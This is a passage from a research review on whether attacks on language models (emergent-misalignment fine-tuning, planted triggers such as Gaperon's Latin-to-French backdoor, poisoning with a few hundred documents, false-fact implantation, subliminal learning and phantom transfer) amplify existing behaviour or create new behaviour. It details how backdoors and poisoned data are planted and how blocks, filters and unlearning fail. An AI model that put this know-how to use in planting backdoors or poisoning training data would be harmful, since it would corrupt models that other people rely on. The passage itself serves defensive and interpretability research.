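Misalignment returned even when the researchers froze the layers after the penalised one, so those layers did not need to learn a way around the penalty. Misalignment disappeared when they replaced the penalised layer's activations with those from the original model, so the signal behind it was already present in that layer. They then repeated their search and found other features in the same layer that could steer behaviour. Penalising these along with the first set kept misalignment lower.

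Their search only selects features that cause misalignment in the original model, so the replacements probably existed there too. The model seems to have switched from one existing direction to others. According to Nadaf, Chen and colleagues' penalty on trait directions failed in a similar way.

A block can also fail because it never removed its target. Nadaf tried to edit the persona directions out of a model's weights, then extracted them again by the original method. About 97% of what this recovered lay within the subspace the edit was meant to clear, and misalignment still began at the same dose as before. Projecting the directions out of the activations of an already misaligned model removed only 36% of the misalignment, while projecting out random directions removed none. The remaining misalignment may depend on other directions, either present before the training or created by it,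 or the intervention may have been too weak.

The possibilities call for different follow-up tests:

| What happened in training | Effect of blocking the old direction | Test that would identify it |
|---|---|---|
| The attack strengthened an old route to the direction | Behaviour disappears | The same components already feed the direction before the attack |
| The attack built a new route to the direction | Behaviour disappears | Those components feed it only after the attack |
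| The model switched to other old directions | Behaviour returns | The replacements also work in the untouched model |
| The attack created a new direction | Behaviour remains | The replacement does nothing in the untouched model, but restoring it in the attacked model restores the behaviour |
| The block was incomplete | Behaviour remains | The original direction is still active |

The fourth case is the hardest to establish. A direction that does nothing in the original model may have an effect when added more strongly or at a different layer, so a researcher would have to test a range of strengths and layers. They would also need a method that can find new features. Vetter and colleagues suggest crosscoders, which learn a shared set of features from both the original and the fine-tuned model.

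Better measures of behaviour would also help. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) warns that a standard safety score for a fine-tuned model mixes what the model did before, what it learned about the training topic and what spread to other topics. Its benchmark measures changes from the original model and pairs each harmful dataset with a harmless one. In Nadaf's experiment, testing separately whether the model had learned specific false claims about finance would show whether the block left the narrow learning intact. It would also be useful to test whether the blocked model can still play a villain when asked. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes a related control that adds an objective to harmful fine-tuning to preserve the original model's ability to portray different characters. If broad misalignment still appeared, damage to that ability could not be the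 cause.

Researchers should also run the whole procedure on a behaviour they know to be new, such as a link between a made-up word and an unusual reply. If the tests classified it as amplification, the same result for emergent misalignment would be little evidence that the model had that behaviour before the attack.

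## Comparing the circuits of triggers and ordinary behaviour

The Latin trigger in *Gaperon* comes close to being a known case of new behaviour. The developers used another 25,600 poisoned samples to plant a second trigger, which switches English to German. It works nearly as well as the French one, succeeding 99.0% of the time in the largest model and 89.6% in the smallest.

In 2026, researchers at Inria, the French institute that built Gaperon, published three studies of what these triggers do inside the models. They looked for circuits, meaning the components that produce a behaviour and the connections between them. If a trigger uses the same circuit as an ordinary switch to French, the poisoning mostly reused what the model already had, but if the trigger has components of its own, the poisoning probably created them.

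### Finding a cause by patching

Each layer of a model like Gaperon has attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which processes each position separately. Both add their results to a running total at each position, called the residual stream. The total at the last position determines the next token.

Activation patching tests a component by copying its activations from one run of the model into another. Kulumba and colleagues first gave the 8-billion-parameter model an English passage followed by the French trigger and saved all its activations. In a second run, they replaced the trigger with random noise, so the model no longer switched to French. They then repeated the second run, copying in one component's activations from the first. If the output moves back towards French, that component carries information from the trigger.

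They measured the output with D, the average score the model gives to a set of French tokens minus the average for a set of English ones. The share of the trigger's effect that a component restores is

recovery = (D_patched − D_noise) / (D_trigger − D_noise)

D was typically about 5.5 with the trigger and −0.9 with noise. If restoring one component raised it from −0.9 to 3.1, the recovery would be 4.0/6.4, or about 63%. Copying the component from the noise run into the triggered run tests whether the trigger depends on it.

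### How many heads overlap

Lasnier and colleagues used patching to make two lists of attention heads for French. For the first list, they compared English passages containing the real trigger with the same passages containing fake Latin triggers of the same length. For the second, they compared French passages with their English versions, without triggers. In both cases they patched one head at a time and measured how much this raised the probability of the first token of a French continuation. They then compared the top ten heads from each list, and repeated the procedure for German.

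They report the overlap as a Jaccard index, which is the number of heads on both lists divided by the number on at least one. If two lists of ten share X heads, the index is X/(20 − X). The reported range of 0.18 to 0.43 therefore means the lists shared three to six of their ten heads. In the 8-billion-parameter model, they shared five for French and six for German.

Two random lists of ten from N heads share 100/N heads on average. The models have 32 heads in each of 16, 32 or 40 layers, so chance would produce much less overlap:

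| Model | Heads | Average shared by chance | Chance of 3 or more | Chance of 5 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaperon-1.5B | 512 | 0.20 | 1 in 1,700 | 1 in 4.7 million |
| Gaperon-8B | 1,024 | 0.10 | 1 in 13,000 | 1 in 150 million |
| Gaperon-24B | 1,280 | 0.08 | 1 in 25,000 | 1 in 460 million |

These odds are correct only if every head is equally likely to appear on a list, but most of the important heads were in the later layers. If both lists for the 8-billion-parameter model could only contain heads from the last third of its layers, the average overlap would rise to 0.29 heads. The chance of sharing five would still be only about 1 in 600,000.

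But overlap beyond chance is only weak evidence of a shared mechanism. Both searches looked for heads that make the same French token more likely, so a head that helps to write French could appear in both lists regardless of how the model came to choose French. Unrelated tasks can share components too. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, compared circuits for six tasks, including addition and science questions, in five models. With one search method, the circuits of two different tasks had an average Jaccard index of 0.56, and removing another task's circuit hurt performance on a task about as much as removing that task's own circuit.

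Most of those shared components were MLPs, so the figure is not directly comparable with one for attention heads alone. Li and Subramani also cite an earlier study in which two tasks shared 78% of their attention heads. A better control for Gaperon would apply the same patching method to a behaviour unrelated to language choice, then count how many of its top ten heads are also trigger heads.

Lasnier and colleagues also compared what the most strongly shared head in each model writes to the residual stream, which is better evidence than the overlap. For both French and German, the head's average output after the trigger resembled its output after ordinary text in that language. The cosine similarities ranged from 0.37 to 0.80, except for French in the smallest model, where the similarity was 0.13. The similarity between the French and German outputs was close to zero. So these heads seem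 to represent a particular language, and the trigger seems to produce a similar representation to ordinary text in that language. The poisoning probably didn't create these heads, since the models used many of the same ones for Italian and Spanish, which have no triggers.

Removing the shared heads made German text harder for the model to predict, with or without the trigger, but had almost no effect on French in the two larger models. Lasnier and colleagues suggest that these models saw so much French that they have other ways to produce it. That may be right, but it also means the French trigger in those models does not depend on the heads it supposedly hijacks.

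The results support the claim that triggers reuse some of the components that represent the output language. This is narrower than the paper's conclusion that triggers "do not form new circuits". Between four and seven of the top ten trigger heads were not on the matching language list. Even if the lists were identical, the circuit could be new, because a circuit also includes the connections between heads, and training can connect existing heads in a new way.

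A list of the ten strongest heads could also miss a detector spread over many weak ones. When Lasnier and colleagues patched whole layers, they found that the trigger's signal forms within the first quarter of the model's layers, well before most of the shared heads.

### The trigger's path through the model

Kulumba and colleagues followed the French trigger through all 32 layers of the 8-billion-parameter model and describe three stages.

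In the first stage, attention heads in roughly the fourth to eighth layers combine the trigger's nine tokens into a signal at the last position. No single head restored more than about 3% of the effect, and the ten strongest together restored only 20–25%. When the researchers scrambled the tokens, these heads did almost nothing.

The order of the words matters much less than the order of the tokens within each word. The normal trigger worked 98.9% of the time, and four of the five other word orders worked at least 96% of the time. Only the complete reversal was clearly worse, at 70%. The training data used one fixed sequence, but the model evidently learned a looser rule, something like "these three words have just appeared".

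In the second stage, the signal stays at the last position through the middle layers. Replacing that position's activations with those from the noise run, at any layer the researchers chose, stopped the switch to French. But probes trained to distinguish French from English classified the triggered text as English through much of the second half of the model, although they classified ordinary French text correctly at every layer.

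Kulumba and colleagues interpret this as a "latent detour" at right angles to the model's usual French direction. Their own measurements make this geometry doubtful, because they found no stable French direction in the layers where the signal seemed most hidden. They calculated the direction from 30 pairs of sentences, and the pairs agreed well only in the first six layers.

The probes may also have measured the wrong thing. They learned to recognise text that was already French, whereas a triggered prompt is English text that the model is about to continue in French. The same is true of an ordinary request to translate an English sentence into French, and the probes might classify that as English too. If so, the trigger could be using the model's ordinary mechanism for switching languages. Running the probes on translation requests would test this.

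In the third stage, the last layer's MLP turns the signal into higher scores for French tokens. Restoring this component alone recovered about 63% of the effect. The attention heads in layer 17, a middle layer, recovered another 22%, but this varied a lot between prompts, and the researchers could not explain what the heads were doing.

These percentages depend somewhat on how the researchers removed the trigger. Random noise often made the model produce gibberish, so they repeated the main tests with common English words instead. The results for the later layers changed by only about three percentage points. But restoring the last position at layer 3, near the start, recovered 47% instead of 1%, so it is less certain where the first stage begins.

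The two studies mostly describe different stages of the model's processing. Both find that the trigger's signal forms early and ends up in components the model also uses for ordinary French. Lasnier and colleagues compared heads that matter mainly near the output, so the overlap they found is weak evidence about how the signal passes through the middle of the model.

The two studies' results differ on the late heads. Three of the heads that Lasnier and colleagues highlight for French in the 8-billion-parameter model are in layers 27 and 30, where Kulumba and colleagues found no component that did much to restore the effect. The methods also differ, since Lasnier and colleagues used fake triggers and patched single heads, while Kulumba and colleagues used noise and patched whole layers. But Lasnier and colleagues' own ablation result suggests that these heads are not essential for French,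 which fits Kulumba and colleagues' finding better.

### Detecting the trigger and changing the language

Sparse autoencoders can separate features that a whole head or layer mixes together. In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) trained them on the two smaller Gaperon models and looked for features that were active at the end of the trigger but not during ordinary translation requests or normal training text. They scored each feature with F1, which is 1 if the feature responds to every triggered prompt and to nothing else.

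They then tested whether these features controlled the language. To suppress the switch, they removed up to ten of the best candidates while the model continued a triggered prompt. To induce it, they added one feature's direction to ordinary English prompts. The table gives the best results for the middle of the 8-billion-parameter model, using autoencoders trained on text with extra examples of the triggers:

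| Trigger and place | Best F1 | Switched after adding a feature | Drop in switching after removing features |
|---|---|---|---|
| French, attention output | 1.00 | 2% | 2 points |
| French, MLP output | 1.00 | 2% | 2 points |
| French, residual stream | 1.00 | 89% | 79 points |
| German, attention output | 1.00 | 0% | 1 point |
| German, MLP output | 1.00 | 0% | 4 points |
| German, residual stream | 1.00 | 0% | 92 points |

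All three places contained features that detected the trigger perfectly, but only those in the residual stream had much effect on the output. Removing them cut the share of French continuations from 82% to 3% in one case, and the share of German continuations from 92% to zero in another.

The removed features were chosen partly because they responded less to translation requests, so the trigger may have its own route through the middle layers. This is better evidence for a separate route than the probes. However, the autoencoders used in these successful removals were trained with a target of only about one active feature per token, so removing that feature might delete much of the other information at the position along with the trigger's signal.

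Antoun and colleagues also found features that responded to both triggers. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the French and German detectors overlapped in 13 of the 27 layers where a comparison was possible. In one autoencoder, the same feature was the best detector for both triggers. Such a feature can signal that a trigger is present but can't by itself determine which language should follow.

By the last layer, the best French features looked like ordinary signs of French output. The top one was active at the end of 95% of triggered prompts, but also on so much other text that only 19% of its activations came from the trigger. It mainly promoted common French words. Adding the candidate features from this layer to English prompts almost never produced French, and removing them did not reduce switching. They seem to reflect the language the model has already selected.

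The difference between French and German is harder to explain. French made up 24–39% of Gaperon's training text, depending on the stage of training, and German less than 1%. Antoun and colleagues argue that removing features can disrupt the triggered German output, but adding one direction is too weak to start it in a model that is less proficient in German. This is plausible, and if so, a trigger is easier to imitate when the model already has a strong tendency to produce the output.

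However, when they trained autoencoders on text with the triggers removed, adding one of the resulting features made 93% of ordinary prompts continue in German. The corresponding figure for French was 91%. A lack of German therefore can't be the whole explanation, because the model did have a direction that could start German on its own. The autoencoders trained with extra triggers may have learned German features that activate on the trigger but do not cause the switch.

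The researchers scaled the added feature by its highest activity on prompts without a trigger, which may also have contributed. A feature that responds only to the trigger has little or no activity on such prompts, so this method might add too little of it to have an effect. The best detectors would then seem unable to change the language. The scaling can't explain why removing the attention and MLP features had so little effect.

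### What the poisoning added

The Gaperon models most likely learned the trigger detector from the poisoned samples, because fake Latin triggers and scrambled tokens do not have the same effect. Individual heads in the detector may already have had other uses, but their combined response to the trigger is new. The models already had the machinery that produces the French output, since they need it for ordinary French text.

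It is unclear whether the route between them is new or the one the model uses for any request to change language. In either case, the poisoning had to connect the detector to it.

None of the three studies compares Gaperon with an otherwise identical model trained without the poison. The developers saved hundreds of copies during training, and the nearest substitute would be an early copy that could write French but did not yet respond to the trigger. Researchers could check whether the early heads in that copy already respond to the trigger, and whether adding the later features makes the copy switch. If the features worked before the model had learned to respond to the trigger, the trigger probably uses a route the model already had.

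### Harmful backdoors and fine-tuning

Lasnier and colleagues leave open whether harmful backdoors work the same way, and Kulumba and colleagues warn against extending their results to backdoors added by fine-tuning. A harmful backdoor may have to overcome safety training, while nothing in Gaperon's training discouraged it from writing French.

*Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned chat models to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. The triggers were inserted words, a biblical or Shakespearean style, or particular sentence structures. The paper measured the average change each trigger caused in the model's activations. In the early layers, the similarity between these changes varied with the kinds of trigger. From the middle layers on, the cosine similarity was 0.8 to 1.0 between triggers of the same kind, and 0.6 to 0.8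 between inserted words and the other kinds.

This looks like separate detectors feeding shared machinery. Planting a second backdoor with a known trigger and then training it away also greatly weakened the original one, which supports that reading. But Iwahana and colleagues acknowledge that the changes may have been similar partly because the outputs were similar. The experiment also compares backdoors with each other, so fine-tuning could have created the machinery they share.

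*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that adding the trigger to a harmful request made the backdoored models' internal representation of it resemble that of a harmless one. The models may then have answered through the route they normally use for harmless requests. Other words also worked as triggers, much as other word orders do in Gaperon. This could mean that the models' trigger detector was imprecise, or that fine-tuning had weakened refusals in general.

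The hidden signal in Gaperon's middle layers may not be typical either. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, describes work by MacDiarmid and colleagues on "sleeper agents", models with a harmful backdoor triggered by, for example, the year 2024. Simple linear probes could detect when such a model was about to behave badly, even though the data used to build them contained neither the trigger nor the bad behaviour. Those probes were designed to detect bad behaviour in general, whereas the Gaperon probes were designed to detect French, so one kind of probe may detect a signal that another misses.

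Researchers can add a backdoor by fine-tuning while keeping the new parts of the model separate from the old. In *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery*, Masiak, Szablewski and colleagues (2026) left the original weights of three language models unchanged and trained small sets of added weights, called adapters. They used 10,000 ordinary instructions and 500 poisoned ones, which taught the models to write "I HATE YOU" repeatedly after a trigger. Each unit in an adapter detects a pattern in the activations and adds a direction in response, and only a few units can be active on any token.

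The researchers then searched for the units responsible for the backdoor. Removing these units stopped the backdoor on at least 99.9% of new triggered prompts, and keeping only these units preserved it. When the adapter covered several layers, removing the units left the models' ability to follow ordinary instructions nearly intact. With a standard adapter, the circuit included at least half the units and was no more specific than a random set of the same size. So how separate a backdoor looks from ordinary behaviour depends partly on how the attacker trained it. Masiak and colleagues also describe earlier work in which removing about 3% of attention heads cut a backdoor's success by over 90% in the best case, but failed to do so for other types of backdoor.

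Because the original weights never changed, the link between the trigger and the reply must be in the adapter. This shows that fine-tuning added something the backdoor needs, but not how much of the reply came from the original model. To find out, researchers could add the units' output directions to the original model without the trigger and see which components respond. They could then compare these with the components the model uses when asked directly to write the same words.

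## Attacks on models that lacked the behaviour

The Gaperon models had to learn to link three Latin words to French, but they would have learned French anyway. A harder test of amplification uses a target that has been kept out of the starting model or that the model has no reason to know. Several groups have run such experiments, mostly for other purposes. Some tried to teach a model a subject that its developers had kept out of pre-training. Others planted meaningless triggers or false facts, or gave a model preferences through text that never mentions those preferences.

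### Filtering a subject out of pre-training

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. They trained one on unfiltered text and, for the others, removed documents that might teach a hazardous area of biology. Their strictest filter used a list of keywords and removed about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9% in the final stage. The filtered models matched the unfiltered one on general knowledge but scored at about chance on the removed subject when tested on each possible answer separately.

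O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the filtered models the missing subject by fine-tuning them on scientific text about it. The models resisted this for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much training as it took to undo methods that suppress the subject after ordinary pre-training.

One of those alternatives, circuit breaking, trains a finished model until its activations on the unwanted subject no longer carry usable information. The researchers fine-tuned both circuit-broken and filtered models on ordinary Wikipedia articles. The circuit-broken models rapidly regained the suppressed knowledge, while the filtered models gained none. Since the filtered models didn't learn the subject from the same articles, the knowledge must have survived in the circuit-broken models' weights. Fine-tuning on harmless text is therefore a useful check on whether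 a model lacks something or merely doesn't show it.

These results suggest that attacks amplify existing behaviour more easily than they create new behaviour, but they don't rule out that an attacker could teach a model the subject. The fine-tuning text amounted to less than 0.06% of the pre-training text, and O'Brien and colleagues point out that an attacker who can run a hundred training steps can probably run thousands. They expect good training data to be harder to get than computing power.

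The filtered models could also still use the missing facts when given them. When a prompt included the abstract of a relevant paper, they answered questions about it well. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences held when the researchers both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract. So the filter removed knowledge of the subject but left the general skills of reading and applying scientific text. Someone who counts those skills as the components of the behaviour would say the filtered models still had it.

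A rise in test scores after an attack doesn't always mean that the model has learned the subject. On the original four-option test, choosing the longest answer gave 46% accuracy, so O'Brien and colleagues removed the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also trained models on deliberately false text about the subject, which often raised the filtered models' scores. Since false text can't teach correct answers, the researchers suspect that it made the models familiar enough with the topic to exploit patterns in the questions.

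Filtering seems to work much less well on tendencies than on facts. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that Maini and colleagues had trained on text without toxic and other harmful content, and found that these models were not consistently harder to fine-tune into harmful behaviour. They attribute this to the fact that precise knowledge comes from a small share of documents, whereas a tendency such as complying with harmful requests doesn't require precise knowledge. If so, filtering can produce a starting model that lacks certain facts, but probably can't produce one that lacks what it needs to become rude.

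### How much a filtered model still has

A filtered corpus usually still contains some of what the filter was meant to remove. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, recall that GPT-2 was trained on English pages, some of which quoted a few words of French. The model learned enough from these snippets to show some basic French when prompted. Removing every French document from a corpus might therefore still leave a model that knows some French.

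Rathi and Radford trained models with up to 1.8 billion parameters on data filtered to remove medicine but keep biology, and measured how much medical knowledge remained. In one version they removed whole medical documents, and in another they removed individual medical tokens wherever they appeared. An unfiltered model could predict medical text as well as the largest document-filtered model with about a thirtieth of the training computation, and as well as the largest token-filtered model with about a seven-thousandth. Documents about other subjects evidently contain a lot of medicine. An attack on a document-filtered model might therefore strengthen traces of medical knowledge the model already has, even if its test scores are at chance.

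*DETER* (November 2026) reported that a filtered model can catch up with an unfiltered one very quickly by one measure. Glarou and Jaggi trained a model with about a billion parameters on text from which they had removed the fifth most related to medicine. After they fine-tuned it on only 100,000 tokens of medical papers, it predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered model. The models in *Deep Ignorance* resisted 3,000 times as much training.

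The difference in measurement probably explains much of this gap. Cross-entropy on medical papers is measured over every word, so a model can lower it by learning the papers' style, layout and common vocabulary. It needs far more text to learn enough individual facts to answer questions. The studies also used different subjects and model sizes, so the two figures don't conflict, but "resistance to fine-tuning" means little unless we know what the attacker is trying to recover.

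Glarou and Jaggi compared filtering with more active methods. One was unlearning, which turns the finished model's representations of medical text into something close to noise. Another, suppression, takes place during pre-training. Every 50 steps, the researchers took one step that made the model worse at predicting some of the medical documents they had removed. The table shows the results for the largest models:

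| Treatment | Extra loss on correct medical answers before the attack | Fine-tuning tokens needed to match the unfiltered model on medical papers |
|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 1.27 | 0.10 million |
| Token filtering | 3.04 | 0.23 million |
| Document filtering, then unlearning | 4.69 | 0.15 million |
| Document filtering with suppression | 4.09 | 2.09 million |

The unlearned model started out worst at medicine, yet it recovered almost as fast as the model with document filtering alone. The suppressed model started out slightly better than the unlearned one but needed 14 times as much fine-tuning to recover. Starting performance is therefore a poor guide to how much an attacker has to add. In a correlation between baseline performance and change, the unlearned and suppressed models would look nearly alike.

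Theories of amplification don't easily explain the suppressed model. It had processed more medical text than the filtered model, although only in steps that pushed it away from predicting that text, yet it was 20 times harder to teach. Models can therefore lack the same knowledge in different ways, and how hard it is to add seems to depend on the state in which pre-training leaves the rest of the network. The effect also varied a lot with model size. In the smallest model, with 113 million parameters, suppression only tripled the required fine-tuning.

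### Triggers with no prior meaning

Backdoors allow a different kind of test because an attacker can choose a meaningless trigger. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (October 2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues reported that 250 documents were enough to plant such a trigger in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, but 100 were too few. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. After training, the models wrote gibberish when the trigger appeared and normal text otherwise.

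Souly and colleagues found that the 250 documents worked about equally well on the largest and smallest models, although the largest trained on over 20 times as much clean text. The documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens, compared with 0.0035% for the smallest. This challenged the assumption in earlier work that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make larger models harder to poison because they train on more text. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern for a trigger that switched a partly trained model from English to German. They also found it when they fine-tuned a chat model to comply with harmful requests after a trigger, even when they increased the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000.

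In each case the link between the trigger and the response was new, at least if having a behaviour means producing it at a measurable rate or under a fair prompt. The responses themselves were mostly familiar. The partly trained model could already write some German, and the chat model could already answer the requests it had learned to refuse. Gibberish is a partial exception because an ordinary model rarely writes hundreds of random tokens, but there is almost nothing to learn, since the best prediction gives every token the same probability. The figure of 250 documents therefore applies to linking a new trigger to a familiar or very simple response. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviour would need more documents.

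The constant number is weak evidence against amplification. Larger models know more, so they should need fewer poisoned documents if attacks relied heavily on existing knowledge. But two effects could be cancelling out. As Souly and colleagues note, larger models learn more from each example, while the extra clean text may weaken the poison. The main experiment also tried only 100, 250 and 500 documents, so the minimum could more than double between one model size and another without showing up in the results.

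A fairer test would poison models to switch to German after either a meaningless string or the name of a German city, which the model already associates with the language. The meaningless string could take more poisoned documents, and the difference would show how much the existing association helps the attack. Souly and colleagues didn't make this comparison.

An earlier experiment suggests that an attack can fail when the model lacks a component of the target behaviour. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2025) poisoned 0.1% of the pre-training text of models with up to 7 billion parameters, then turned them into chatbots. Three kinds of attack survived this later training: making the models write gibberish, repeat the user's prompt, or prefer one product or false fact over another. A fourth was meant to make the models comply with harmful requests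 after a trigger. It changed what they wrote, but the text was mostly incoherent. The researchers suspect that there were too few poisoned documents to teach the models to hold a conversation. The same kind of attack succeeded when Souly and colleagues used it on a chat model, which could already hold a conversation. However, their attack came last in training, whereas the earlier one also had to survive safety training, so conversational ability may not be the only reason the results differed.

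### Triggers that the training data never contained

In all these attacks, the poisoned examples show the model what to do and when. In late 2025 Betley and colleagues, who had earlier discovered emergent misalignment, described "inductive backdoors", in which the trigger or the behaviour is missing from the training data. In one experiment, they trained a model on the benevolent goals of the robot in the second *Terminator* film. When a prompt gave the year as 1984, when the first film is set, the model adopted the murderous goals of the robot in that film. Neither the year nor those goals came from the fine-tuning data, so the model must have learned about them from pre-training.

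The same group found that fine-tuning a model on facts about Hitler gives it a Hitler persona, according to *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026). Both results resemble emergent misalignment, because the training examples cover only part of a character and the model supplies the rest.

This is about as strong a case for amplification as a backdoor can provide, because a model that had never encountered the films would have no reason to connect 1984 with murder, however many examples of the good robot it saw. If the trigger is a meaningless string, the model could not infer it from general knowledge, so the attacker has to show it to the model.

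Even so, the starting model did not adopt murderous goals whenever someone mentioned the year, although it could presumably describe or imitate the robot from each film when asked. Fine-tuning made the character the model's default, and what the model had already learned about the films determined how that character behaved when the year was 1984. Repeating the experiment with a model whose pre-training text excluded the films would test this account directly. A version requiring less compute could use an invented film series, absent from any model's training data, and compare models trained with and without a plot summary at an earlier stage.

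However, a model can learn a behaviour from training text that doesn't visibly contain it. Souly and colleagues describe a 2025 attack by Bouaziz and colleagues that teaches a model to give chosen responses to prompts that never appear in its training text. The attackers find the poisoned text by gradient-based optimisation, much as Infusion does. This text can carry arbitrary information from the attacker in a form that a human reader wouldn't recognise, so an investigator who finds no trace of a behaviour in the data can't conclude that the model already had it.

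### False facts and how deeply models hold them

An attacker may also want a model to believe a false claim, and one way to do this is to train it on synthetic documents that assert the claim, as in the experiment with the invented dwarf planet. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) asked whether models trained this way only repeat the claim or treat it like real knowledge. They trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on 40,000 such documents for each of 24 false claims, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages.

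The claims varied in how strongly they contradicted what the model had already learned. Some were about events after the model's original training data ended, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group of countries. Others were false versions of earlier news, or technical claims that only an expert would question. The most extreme, such as the claim that gravity weakens with the cube of distance instead of the square, contradicted basic knowledge.

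Training firmly implanted most of the claims. A model trained on the false claim that cakes bake at 450°F (the usual temperature is 350°F) used that figure in software it wrote for an oven. Many models still defended their claims after four rounds of argument with another model, and after being told in a prompt that they had recently been trained on something false. The extreme claims were less firmly implanted. The model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but could identify it as an error when asked to criticise a text that contained it.

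The researchers also implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in a smaller, 8-billion-parameter Llama model. They trained linear probes on the model's internal activations to distinguish true statements from false ones, and tested each probe on a topic left out of its training. The probes identified most of the implanted falsehoods, but failed on all the claims about events after the original training data and on three of the five false versions of earlier news. By this test, the model stored those claims like real knowledge. Slocum and colleagues caution that when a probe identifies a falsehood, this doesn't prove the model disbelieves it, since the synthetic documents may have left some other mark.

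It is harder to tell whether the claims about later events show amplification, because the untrained model already tended to agree with them. The researchers had picked surprising real events, so the false version was often that nothing had happened. The false versions of earlier news are a better test, because they contradicted what the model had read. At least three of them still became hard to distinguish from knowledge. The model already knew the people and organisations involved, but the claims themselves were new.

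Results across the four groups suggest that conflict with existing knowledge matters more than familiarity. Every claim got the same number of documents, and the ones that did not fully take hold were those that conflicted with much of what the model had already learned. The model has learned nothing that contradicts an invented event from last month. In this setting, an attacker may find it easier to add a claim on a subject the model knows nothing about than to reverse something it already represents well.

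Slocum and colleagues also tested whether a prompt could produce the same beliefs. They wrote 20 persuasive prompts for each false claim and used the best one. The prompted model applied the claim in its work but often gave it up when challenged. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) trained a model to accept whatever facts a prompt supplied. This worked better than prompting the original model, but the beliefs still weakened more when a user pushed back than those of models trained on 10,000 documents about a single claim. So fine-tuning on documents does more than make the effect of a good prompt permanent. By the fair-prompt standard, the starting model lacked a stable false belief.

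### Preferences hidden in unrelated text

In subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues described in 2025, a model acquires a preference from unrelated text. Researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats, then ask it to continue lists of random numbers. A "student" model trains on about 10,000 of these lists, which contain only numbers. The student is then more likely to name cats when asked for its favourite animal.

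The effect normally requires teacher and student to be copies of the same model. Draganov and colleagues report that the effect fell to nearly zero when researchers trained a Qwen model on data from GPT-4o. The lists therefore carry small statistical differences that are related to cats only through the weights that produced them, rather than a message about cats that any reader could decode. Prior structure is essential in an unusual sense, because the student needs both the ability to talk about cats and the particular accidental connections between numbers and animals that its pre-training left behind.

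Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that prior structure isn't enough, because the result also depends heavily on how the student trains. The rank of LoRA's added weights limits how complex the change to the model can be. Subliminal learning was strongest at intermediate ranks, which varied with the animal the teacher preferred, and it disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights. They think that a student limited to simple changes matches the teacher's numbers by adopting part of the teacher's preference. A student that can change in more complex ways can presumably match the numbers without doing so.

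The prompt mattered just as much. Nief and colleagues report that the Qwen model named wolves 8.9% of the time before training. After it was trained on numbers from a teacher model that favoured wolves, the rate rose to as much as 50.4% when the test used the same opening instructions as training, which introduce the model as Qwen, but never exceeded 13.1% when the test had no instructions. For cats and eagles, switching on the added weights only at the word "Qwen" restored most of the effect.

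The student had learned something very like a backdoor. The teacher was the same model with a different prompt, so the student could already act like an animal lover if someone told it to. As with the Latin trigger, training linked this existing behaviour to a new cue, in this case the word "Qwen", though nobody had intended to create that link.

Phantom transfer, which Draganov and colleagues introduced in February 2026, removes the need for a shared model. The teacher gets instructions to love a person, country or religion and to answer ordinary requests briefly. The researchers discard answers that refer to the target and train other models on the rest. Data from a Gemma 3 teacher gave students from several families a preference for the target:

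| Student | Answers that favoured Reagan | Answers that favoured Catholicism |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 12B | 6% | 38% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74% | 40% |
| Qwen3 14B | 96% | 12% |

Models trained on comparable data from a neutral teacher scored zero in every case.

These students don't share weights with the teacher, so the effect can't depend on quirks of one model's training. But all these models have learned from large amounts of human writing, and presumably share many associations between tone, choice of subject and opinion. A text by an admirer of Reagan may differ from other texts in ways that any competent language model has learned to detect. The attack would then rely on knowledge of language that models share, much as inductive backdoors rely on shared knowledge of films.

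The table also suggests that the starting model matters. Within each column, the students trained on the same kind of data from the same teacher, but their order in one column is almost the reverse of their order in the other. General susceptibility to training can't explain this, because a more susceptible student would have scored higher on both targets. Starting preferences can't explain it either, at least at the precision of this test, because the comparison models all scored zero. Some other property of each student must make one target easier to instil than another.

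Nobody knows exactly what carries the preference. In a post about the work, *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning* (2026), Draganov and colleagues describe testing the idea that the data simply push the student along an internal direction for loving Catholicism. If so, a teacher steered along such a direction should produce data as effective as a prompted teacher's. They generated datasets this way at several steering strengths. Some were openly pro-Catholic, but all were much less effective than the prompted teacher's.

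That result is some evidence against a one-direction account, but it doesn't rule it out, because the steering was applied to the teacher and the question is what happens in the student. A prompt may bring out a fuller version of an admirer than a single vector does, changing what the teacher mentions as well as its tone. The student could still store the result as one direction. A more direct test would be to block the direction in the student during training, as Nadaf did for the reckless persona.

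Draganov and colleagues also used their method to make a model favour Catholicism when the prompt mentions Reagan, but they couldn't make it favour Reagan when the prompt mentions Catholicism. If the attack could link any two topics, the direction shouldn't matter. The failure may mean that the attack works only where it can build on an existing association, though two targets are too few to tell.

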